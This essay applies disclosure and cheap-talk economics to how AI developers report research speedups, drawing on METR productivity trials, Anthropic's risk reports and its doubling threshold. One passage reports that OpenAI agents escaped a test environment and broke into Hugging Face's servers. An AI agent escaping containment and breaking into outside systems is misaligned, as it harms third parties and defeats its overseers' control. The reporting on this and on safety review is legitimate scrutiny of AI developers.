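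Smith also shows that shifting or stretching the range of possible values does not change the chance of disclosure. If speedups ranged from 1 to 5, a third of the developers who had measured theirs would still stay silent at p = 0.75. A general belief that AI is transforming research therefore gives developers no extra reason to publish, unless it also convinces outsiders that developers have measured their speedups.

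*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) models investors who have private information about a firm. When investors are unsure whether the manager knows the firm's value, better private information helps them tell, and managers with bad news disclose more often. When the manager certainly knows the value but disclosure is costly, better-informed investors lead managers to disclose less often. In a simpler version of the first case, if outsiders find out half the time whether a silent developer has measured, the disclosure threshold at p = 0.75 falls from 1.67 to 1.46.

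### Why ignorance is believable

Unlike a company that claims not to know its sales, a company that says it does not know its research speedup may well be telling the truth, because AI's effect is hard to measure even for a single programming task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then usually decided whether they could use AI for that task. They completed 246 tasks.

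The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They believed the speedup was 1.25 (1/0.8), when the measured speedup was 0.84 (1/1.19). Experts also predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

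The programmers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is what an AI company asks its staff to estimate in a survey.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in late 2026. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they had worked for an average of five years on projects with over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found that this familiarity left less for AI to add. The more lasting result is that people who had spent many hours with the tools thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

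METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the 10 programmers who had taken part in the earlier trial took 18% less time (a speedup of about 1.22), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (about 1.04). Both confidence intervals included zero change. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable and probably understated the true effect.

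The trial lost programmers who refused to work without AI, and it also lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each without AI and four with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and two with it. The full list takes 80 hours without AI and 36 with it, a speedup of 2.2. If the programmer submits only the eight five-hour tasks, the measured speedup is 1.25.

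METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them choosier. Some participants ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken, and one participant never finished a task without AI.

A newer design doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because this compares two models, turning it into a research speedup would require knowing how much Opus 4.6 helps compared with no AI, and measuring that would again mean asking people to give up AI.

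Tests of the models themselves are not an easy substitute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Company records also leave room for doubt. Kwa (2026), in a note that some colleagues at METR disagree with, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic model each researcher becomes 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job and helps less with the most important code, the multiplier falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Raising these multipliers to the power of 0.55, Redwood Research's exponent, gives a research speedup of about 1.4 to 1.8.

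Anthropic could narrow that range with data it already holds, such as how its researchers divide their time. In its April 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company also estimated that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a doubling, though it has not published its method. A developer that makes such a statement can claim not to know the exact figure, but it cannot claim not to know whether the figure is closer to 1 or to 3.

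### Choosing not to measure

In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm is informed, but a developer can also choose not to measure. Chan and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a company to track staff surveys, headcount, compute use and the split of research spending between capital and labour, but consider randomised trials much more work. METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity specialists how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become, instead of relying on individuals to judge their own. A large developer that has no estimate by late 2026 has probably made little effort to produce one.

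Whether a developer gains by measuring depends partly on the law. In the example with p = 0.75, a developer that does not measure gets 1.67. One that measures finds a figure below the threshold a third of the time and can hide it, which also yields 1.67. Otherwise it publishes the figure, which averages 2.33. Its expected value is 1/3 × 1.67 + 2/3 × 2.33, or 2.11. The option to hide bad results makes measuring worth 0.44, even if the developer never uses the figure for anything else.

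Now suppose a law requires developers to publish any estimate they hold, and inspectors enforce it perfectly. Investors then know that a silent developer has not measured, so they value it at 2. A developer that measures can also expect an average valuation of 2, so the gain from measuring falls from 0.44 to zero, and the developer still has to pay for the measurement.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite described this effect in 1985, for a seller who can test a product before selling it. If testing is cheap and buyers cannot see whether the seller has tested, they suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result. The seller therefore tests and reveals the result even without a legal duty to do so. If the law requires sellers to disclose what they know, buyers no longer have this suspicion, and the seller may stop testing.

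In Steven Shavell's 1994 analysis, the cost of acquiring information varies among sellers and buyers don't know each seller's cost, which is closer to the case of AI developers. When disclosure is voluntary, sellers spend too much on information because they profit from good results and can hide bad ones. A duty to disclose removes that excess, but sellers still have a reason to seek information that is useful in itself. A developer that needs to know its speedup to decide how many chips its research agents should get would still measure it. But it has no reason to count the benefit to regulators and the public, so under such a duty it may measure less than they need.

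A duty to measure does not have this drawback, because the developer can no longer choose ignorance. In the model without a proprietary cost, it would be enough on its own. If everyone knew that every developer had measured, p would be 1, the threshold would fall to 1, and even the weakest developers would have nothing to gain from silence. With a proprietary cost of 0.4, the threshold would fall only to 1.8, so the law would also have to require publication to get developers below that level to disclose. OpenAI's proposal that companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement would combine both duties, though such progress is broader than a research speedup.

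Such a rule would have to specify what counts as measuring, or a company could comply with a quick poll like the one in Anthropic's February risk report, which METR faulted for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Since there is no settled method for measuring the speedup itself, a rule could start with the underlying records. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of these records, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

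Lawsuits and investigations give a developer another reason not to measure, because a court or regulator may later demand any estimate the developer has on file. A low estimate could embarrass a company whose executives have told investors that AI is transforming its research, as could a high one if the company has told regulators the effect is small. Managers who fear this may prefer informal impressions to a careful study.

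The fear reinforces itself. If it stops some developers from measuring, outsiders have less reason to suspect that a silent developer is hiding a figure, so the others gain less by measuring. In the example, if p falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the gain falls from 0.44 to 0.34. Nobody outside the companies knows whether any AI developer has avoided measuring for this reason. Once a developer has a figure, fear of legal trouble can also lead it to publish, because it may worry more about being caught hiding the figure than about publishing it.

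### After the first report

A developer that publishes its speedup once has shown that it can measure it. Suppose investors put the chance that it had measured at 75% before the report and at 96% for the following year. The speedup they infer from silence then falls from 1.67 to 1.33. If the developer's figure that year is 1.5, it will publish, whereas without the earlier report it would have stayed silent.

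Smith cites a 2008 paper by Eti Einhorn and Amir Ziv that extends the Jung and Kwon model. In their version, disclosure is costly, and managers who are informed in one period are more likely to be informed in the next. Firms that disclose in one period therefore tend to disclose in the next.

A developer that foresees this may decide not to start publishing. If its next figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, losing the excuse of ignorance lowers its expected value next year from 2.11 to 2.03. Publishing this year is then worthwhile only if the current figure is worth at least 0.08 more than silence, which raises the threshold for a first report from 1.67 to about 1.75. The threshold rises further the more years the developer expects the excuse to be useful.

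Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to keep publishing measures of AI's role in their research, which makes it harder for them to blame a gap on not having measured. If a series that used to rise suddenly disappears, readers should suspect that it has stopped rising. METR's November assessment has also weakened Anthropic's excuse for silence about its overall speedup.

A developer may publish no speedup figure simply because it tried and failed to get a reliable one. METR published a clear result in 2025 but could not get a reliable one from its next trial, because AI use had become too widespread for the method to work. Readers had little reason to suspect METR of hiding something, since it released the raw results and explained what had gone wrong. Dye's model assumes that an uninformed manager cannot prove ignorance, but a developer that publishes its failed attempt, or lets an evaluator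 inspect it, can come fairly close to proving it.

### Noise that hides deliberate silence

Even when everyone knows that a developer has measured its speedup, readers may not notice that it hasn't published the result. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a paper that the accounting scholar Jeremy Bertomeu has presented, models investors who rely on AI systems to read company disclosures. The AI never misses a published figure, but when there is none it invents a random one, and the investor cannot tell whether a figure is real. The investor therefore doesn't suspect a silent firm of withholding bad news, unless the invented figure is so low that no firm would have published it.

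In the speedup example, all developers would publish if no investors relied on these AI systems. If all investors rely on them, and the invented figures are drawn from the same range of 1 to 3 as the real ones, developers with speedups below 2 stay silent. If half of investors rely on them and the rest read everything correctly, the threshold is 1.59 and 29% of developers stay silent. Invented figures also make real ones less valuable. When half of investors rely on AI, those investors value a true report of 3 at only 2.5, because it might be invented.

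The paper tests the assumption by asking ChatGPT 3.5 for the earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. ChatGPT answered wrongly 61.5% of the time for companies that had issued no forecast, compared with 23.3% for those that had. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies followed by analysts with technical backgrounds issued fewer forecasts relative to other companies, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate. The drop fits the theory, but those companies may also have differed in how AI affected their business. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and the effect should shrink as AI systems get better at recognising when a figure does not exist.

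Research speedups may be unusually prone to this problem, because an AI system asked for Anthropic's speedup could easily return the fourfold staff estimate or the eightfold rise in code. A developer could prevent much of the confusion by stating prominently that it has not published a speedup, but a developer hiding a low figure has no reason to correct a reader who believes the speedup is fourfold.

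## When claims cannot be checked

In the threshold models, a developer can withhold its speedup but can't lie about it. Much of what developers say about their research doesn't fit that assumption, because outsiders have no way to catch a false statement. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements, which economists call cheap talk. The amount depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

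### What words alone can convey

Suppose the developer whose speedup is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3 wants investors to believe a figure 0.2 above the truth, but not much higher, perhaps because disappointed investors would punish it later. Investors then can't rely on the exact numbers it announces. If they took the numbers at face value, a developer with a speedup of 1.5 would announce 1.7. Investors would learn to subtract 0.2, so the developer would announce 1.9, and so on.

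A vaguer claim can work. Suppose the developer says only whether its speedup is below or above some cutoff a. Investors who hear "below" expect the middle of the lower range, (1 + a)/2, and those who hear "above" expect (a + 3)/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff wants them to believe a + 0.2. It is indifferent between the two statements only if that figure lies halfway between the two beliefs:

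a + 0.2 = (a + 2)/2, so a = 1.6.

Investors believe a developer's speedup is 1.3 if it says "below 1.6" and 2.3 if it says "above 1.6". A developer whose speedup is actually 1.5 would like them to believe 1.7. Since 1.7 is closer to 1.3 than to 2.3, it truthfully says "below", because saying "above" would exaggerate more than it wants.

If the developer wants investors' beliefs to be b above the truth, the cutoff between two statements is 2 − 2b. At b = 0.5 the cutoff reaches 1, so every developer says "above" and investors learn nothing. The table shows the most information that talk can convey and how much that information reduces the average squared error in investors' beliefs.

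| Desired exaggeration | Credible statements | What investors believe | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 1.27; 1.27 to 1.93; above 1.93 | 1.13; 1.6; 2.47 | 81% |
| 0.2 | Below 1.6; above 1.6 | 1.3; 2.3 | 63% |
| 0.4 | Below 1.2; above 1.2 | 1.1; 2.1 | 27% |
| 0.5 or more | None | 2 | 0% |

Developers that only want the highest possible price, as in the earlier examples, belong in the last row. Investors may also ignore talk that could have been informative. The developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully, so investors are right to ignore what it says.

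When a developer wants to look fast, its claims of a low speedup are more informative than its claims of a high one. "Below 1.6" leaves a range 0.6 wide, while "above 1.6" leaves a range 1.4 wide. The reverse is true when the developer wants to look slow, as it might when writing for a regulator.

### From audited spending to "significantly faster"

Few speedup claims are pure cheap talk. The table ranks five kinds, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

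| Claim | Example | Who could check it | What the check would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited spending | Research costs in a company's accounts | An auditor with invoices and payroll records | Whether the money made research faster |
| Logged code share | AI wrote over 80% of merged code (Anthropic) | Anyone with access to the code records | What the code was worth |
| Tasks graded by the developer's own model | 76% success on the most open-ended tasks (Anthropic) | An outsider who regrades a sample | Whether the tasks are typical of research |
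| Staff impressions | A median estimate of 4 times the output (Anthropic) | An outsider could repeat the survey but not confirm the answers | Whether staff judge their own work correctly |
| "Significantly faster" | Anthropic's August risk report | Nobody, until the company defines it | How much faster |

Readers learn least about the research speedup from the claims that are easiest to check. An auditor can confirm a research budget almost to the dollar, but a company can spend heavily on agents without speeding up its research. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the appendix to its September post, where it says that code output is easy to collect but hard to interpret, while measures closer to research progress are hard to develop and validate.

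Figures from a developer's own grader are in the middle of the table because outsiders could check them against the transcripts but usually can't get access. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the sessions that really succeeded and 30% of those that failed. If the true success rate rises from 40% to 60%, the reported rate rises from 54% to 66%. This grader overstates the agents' success rate but understates its 20-point rise as 12 points. A grader that became more lenient over time would exaggerate the improvement.

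Outsiders could check this with a small sample. If the true rate is about 76%, regrading 200 randomly chosen sessions would let them estimate it to within about six percentage points. The developer could show them the sessions in confidence, so rivals would learn little.

### True statements that mislead

A developer can give a false impression with true statements. In its June essay, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview could make the code that trains a small AI model run about 52 times faster, up from about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times faster. The speedup is real, but it measures how fast a program runs rather than how fast research proceeds, and its size depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the figure as a real-world training speedup,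 but someone could leave out that warning and mislead readers without saying anything false.

The essay also describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes did not save the company four years of work.

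Even a sound estimate of how much faster people work can be several times the research speedup. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in which case research goes 2 to 3 times as fast only if labour goes 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the labour figure to perhaps 10. On this reasoning, the average of 12 in Anthropic's staff poll is compatible with models improving only twice as fast as before, and the company could truthfully quote whichever figure suited it.

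The choice of cutoff can mislead too. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described research as significantly faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader could reasonably have taken this to mean a factor of 1.3. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic suspected that this was, if anything, an overestimate, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

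### Puffery and the claims investors can sue over

American securities law penalises false or misleading statements about facts that matter to investors. Courts make an exception for puffery, which means claims so vague or promotional that no reasonable investor would rely on them. The exception resembles cheap-talk theory, since it rests on the assumption that investors ignore words that carry no information. It also gives a company that fears lawsuits a reason to say "significantly faster" instead of "1.8 times faster".

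The federal appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, has ruled in several cases on which statements are too vague for investors to sue over. In *In re Cutera* (2010), a maker of medical lasers had described its employee relations as good. The court called this the kind of vague optimism that investors don't rely on. In *In re Quality Systems* (2017), executives at a health software company had told investors that its sales pipeline was growing as before. The court let the investors' lawsuit proceed because the executives had concretely described the pipeline's past and present state, and company records could contradict that description.

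Vague statements can lose their legal protection if the speaker knows they are untrue. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a clothing retailer had described its inventory as "in good shape", and shareholders alleged that managers knew much of it was nearly worthless. The federal appeals court in New York held that, if so, the description went beyond puffery. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that investors would need to interpret it fairly.

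Of the statements considered here, OpenAI's statement that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" is the closest to puffery. It gives no amount or baseline, and OpenAI presents it as an impression that many of its staff share. To challenge the statement, an investor would probably need evidence like that alleged in *Novak*, such as internal records showing that research had not sped up at all.

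Anthropic has said that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. This statement is not puffery, because it compares a specific quantity across two periods and anyone with the logs could check it. But an investor who took it for an eightfold research speedup would have a weak case, because the company warned in the same essay that the figure overstates the productivity gain.

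The August statement combines a vague claim, "significantly faster," with one that evidence could contradict, "not yet by a factor of 2." The second claim matched the company's central estimate, so a court would probably not call it false. A plaintiff could better argue, under *Omnicare*, that the statement left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how plausible a higher figure seemed. Even so, most securities plaintiffs complain that they paid too much, while a company that understates its speedup mainly harms investors who sold too cheaply. Securities law also doesn't protect the people with most reason to object, who read the risk report to judge the danger.

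### Enforcement against false AI claims

Regulators have mostly pursued companies that claimed to use AI in ways they did not, known as AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000. Delphia had said it fed clients' data into a machine learning system to choose investments, which it had never done. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not substantiate the claim.

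Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, settled with the SEC in January 2025 over its claim that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders. Most orders still required human help. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

The case closest to a claim about research automation is that of Nate, a shopping app. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed over 90% of purchases without human help, when the true share was effectively zero and contract workers entered the orders by hand. Nate was a private company, so developers can face such charges even if they are not listed on a stock exchange.

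The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission said the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general text.

Investors are suing more often too. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) counts 7 American securities class actions over misleading AI statements in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 by mid-September 2025. At that pace, 2025 would end with about 17, a smaller increase than the near-exponential rise the post describes.

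In all these enforcement cases, investigators could check the claim against something observable, such as who entered an order or how often a detector was right. To prove that a developer had exaggerated its research speedup, they would have to show how fast its research would have gone without AI. Developers therefore take more legal risk when they publish proxies, such as success rates or the share of code written by AI, than when they claim a speedup. The exception would be a developer whose own documents gave a much lower estimate than the one it published.

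### Reputation, evaluators and auditors

A developer that reports repeatedly can lose credibility if it is caught exaggerating. Suppose being believed is worth 0.1 to it each quarter, on the scale of the running example, and it discounts the future by 5% a quarter. Its future credibility is then worth 0.1 × 0.95/0.05 = 1.9. An exaggeration that gains 0.5 today is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 0.5/1.9, or 26%. If managers look only two years ahead, future credibility is worth about 0.64 and the threshold rises to 78%. Reputation therefore deters exaggeration least when managers care most about the near future, as they might just before selling shares.

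Exposure also requires someone to find out the truth. Anthropic now has a short record that outsiders can test. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling, in August as not yet a doubling, and in November as possibly about to reach one. Mowshowitz also reports an estimate of at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment. METR's estimate of about 2 was slightly higher than any of these statements claimed. That is some evidence that Anthropic does not habitually exaggerate, though a company worried about regulation would also tend to understate its speedup.

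Outside evaluators can check more, because they can compare a company's public statements with its internal documents. Readers learned about the gap between the two versions of the August report only because METR had read both. How far readers can trust an evaluator depends partly on the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

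A veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose half of all reviews would be critical, and companies veto half of those. Only a third of the published reviews would be critical, and readers who don't know about the vetoes would trust developers too much. Requiring evaluators to announce each review before they begin would remove most of this problem, because readers could see when a review was missing.

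Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, who will also verify safety practices and report incidents. They will have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to the company. Having several evaluators should make it harder for a company to rely on the friendliest one. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report and whatever else Anthropic knows, so that disclosure does not depend on the company's consent.

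Auditors are better suited to claims near the top of the table. They could trace a code share back to the logs and check whether the company had counted the same way each time. That check would have been useful when OpenAI tightened its definition of task success between September and November. But an ordinary audit covers a company's financial statements, not its agent hours or success rates, so a developer would have to commission the extra work.

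### Staff who can contradict the company

Employees often know when a published figure misrepresents their work, and they can speak up before an evaluator arrives. Some have complained about pressure on research that reflects on their employer. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, and TechBriefly (2026) quotes an internal farewell message describing a "growing tension" between rigorous analysis and acting as an informal promoter of the company.

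OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised the question of how freely staff can talk to outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October 2026 and reported that the three were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the researchers denied mishandling sensitive information.

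OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It called the conduct a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but gave no further details.

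Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

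Both accounts are plausible given what is public. A company that lets evaluators see its secrets needs staff to follow rules about what they share, and leaks could make it less willing to let evaluators in. But if the rules are unclear, or managers enforce them selectively, staff will tell evaluators less than they should. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI until the week before.

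That fear would matter even if OpenAI were entirely right about the three researchers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's published figure is exaggerated. If staff would publicly contradict an exaggerated figure half the time, and never an accurate one, their silence lowers the reader's estimate to about 18%. If fear means they would do so only a tenth of the time, their silence lowers the estimate to just 28% or so, and an honest company loses most of the credibility it would have gained from that silence. OpenAI could limit the damage by telling staff exactly what they may share with evaluators and by letting an independent person read the investigation's findings in confidence.

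## When a high figure invites regulation

A developer may understate its speedup because a high figure can prompt an investigation, new obligations or public hostility. Since the 1970s, accounting researchers have studied how companies report their profits to limit such consequences, which they call "political costs".

### The political cost hypothesis

Watts and Zimmerman (1978), in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, asked why companies lobby over accounting rules. Part of their answer was that politicians treat high reported profits as a reason to act, especially against large and visible companies. They explained that a company can discourage government action by reporting lower profits, and so protect its future cash flows.

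Watts and Zimmerman tested the idea on a proposal to restate company accounts for inflation. Suppose a company bought a machine for $100 million and charges $10 million a year against profit as it wears out. If prices have since doubled, the restated charge is $20 million, so reported profit falls by $10 million even though the company has spent nothing extra. The hypothesis predicts that large companies whose profits would fall this way should favour the change, while others should oppose it if the extra bookkeeping costs enough to make lobbying worthwhile. Companies' submissions to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, fitted the prediction. But large companies differ from small ones in many ways besides visibility, and a submission shows only which rule a company wanted.

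American producers can ask for protection from imports that have injured them, and the International Trade Commission, the federal agency that investigates, counts weak profits as evidence of injury. In 1991 Jennifer Jones studied the profits reported by 23 companies from five industries, including cars, steel and footwear. She examined accruals, the part of profit that does not come from cash flow, because managers have some freedom in estimating items such as bad debts. She predicted each company's normal accruals from its change in sales and its stock of plant and equipment, and treated the remainder as the managers' choice. During the investigations, that remainder lowered reported profits.

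Later work weakened the evidence, though the direction of the effect is better established than its size. In 1995 Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney showed that tests of this kind usually miss manipulation worth 1% to 5% of a company's assets, and too often wrongly indicate it at companies with extreme results. Companies seeking import relief tend to be doing badly, so some of what Jones measured may have been honest write-downs. But poor performance is unlikely to explain everything, because in 1992 Steven Cahan had found similar accruals among companies under antitrust investigation, and those companies are not necessarily struggling.

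An AI developer has more freedom in reporting its speedup than these companies had in reporting their profits. It can choose the baseline, the measure and the date, and no auditor checks the result.

### How a regulator should read silence

Suppose a regulator imposes burdens in proportion to the speedup it expects, and the developer cares only about those burdens. As before, speedups are equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3. If the regulator infers nothing from silence, it assumes a silent developer has the average speedup of 2, so every developer below 2 publishes. The regulator then expects an average of 2.5 from those still silent, so developers between 2 and 2.5 publish too. This continues until only a developer at 3 does no worse by staying silent.

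Unravelling and Grossman's rule about the box of apples therefore both reverse when the reader is a regulator. If a company that wants to look slow says its speedup is below 2, a sceptical reader should assume it is only just below 2. A reader who had applied this rule to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would have come close to the company's private estimate.

### What a high speedup can set off

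The closest thing to a speedup trigger is in developers' own safety frameworks, voluntary policies that tie stronger safeguards to what their models can do. These include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Three sets of public rules also bear on how developers use AI internally: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53 and which takes effect in January 2027; and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

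| Framework or rule | What it turns on | Role of a speedup figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | AI that could replace all the company's research staff, or a doubled pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation | A number, but for the pace of progress |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025), highest level | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A number, but for the pace of progress |
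| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | No number |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly the computing power used in training and the company's revenue | None |
| EU code of practice | Capabilities that could create systemic risks, including automating AI research | None; each company sets its own risk levels |

None of the public rules depends on a speedup figure, but a high figure could still matter under them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A developer whose research had doubled in speed would find it hard to omit this from a serious assessment. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, which should make candour less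 politically risky.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow the safety framework they publish under it. A company that wrote a speedup threshold into that framework would turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, which limits the legal force of its threshold.

Political costs can arise without any formal trigger. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before became national news (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Within a month, the company faced calls for a congressional subpoena, and a British committee asked it for the unredacted report. Answering questions can also prompt more. After Anthropic replied to an inquiry about its models' security incidents, the office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress,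 sent a follow-up letter calling what the company had disclosed "troubling on its own terms" and pointing out that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. That exchange concerned security rather than speed, but it gives other developers a reason to answer briefly.

### Anthropic's threshold of 2

The factor of 2 in the August risk report refers to a formal threshold. Anthropic had earlier made "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" a separate level in its policy, and the version in force since 8 July 2026 defines it. The threshold is reached only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the pace it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part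 of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

Because progress compounds, doubling its pace much more than doubles a year's gain. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the training compute and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. At twice the pace, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9²). A pace of 1.97, the figure METR derived from one leading indicator, gives a gain of about 76-fold, while a pace of 1.3 gives only 17-fold. A reader who knows only that the pace is below 2 can't tell which of these gains is closer to the actual one.

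According to the policy, doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Under Redwood Research's weighting, models improve twice as fast only when research goes 2.5 times as fast (2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2). Anthropic could therefore report an eightfold rise in code in June and still be short of its threshold in August, even though such a rise makes researchers more than twice as productive under Kwa's simplest assumptions.

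By the time it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security projects, and to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to check them for problems. Crossing the threshold also makes an outside review of its risk report compulsory if redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions themselves. If the company crossed the threshold with clear evidence that no competitor would soon match it, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

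Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and it can rewrite the policy, which it revised four times between April and July 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer that technically crosses a threshold without apparent harm to change the threshold or find another way around it.

### Understatement or honest uncertainty

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Its public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was firmer than the private version. According to Brinsa, the private version put the gain just below 2 and included the possibility that it was higher. METR read both versions and thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

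The two versions differ in the direction that the political cost hypothesis predicts. Anthropic also had a reason to avoid crossing the threshold, since Mowshowitz judged that it was not close to finishing all the safeguards it had planned for that point. Developers have an especially strong temptation to make small, favorable choices of method when they are near a cutoff. A developer whose two equally defensible methods give 1.96 and 2.04 can escape the new duties by reporting 1.96, whereas a developer at 2.6 would need a much less defensible method.

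Other parts of the report don't look like an attempt to seem harmless. On the doubling threshold, the company said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reports. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and revealed that it was using an unreleased model more capable than its best public one. By contrast, METR had criticised the company's February report, in a May review, for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

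Anthropic also had an innocent reason to care little about the last few hundredths, since the difference between 76 and 81 is small compared with the danger it fears most. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the company called the threshold "a potential early warning" and described that danger as a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

A reader deciding how soon to prepare would still have wanted the private estimate. Suppose it was 1.95, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure was above 2 would then be about 43%. Lowering the estimate to 1.85, because the company suspected it was too high, would reduce that chance to about 31%. On these numbers, "not yet" is more likely to be right than wrong, but the risk of error is still large.

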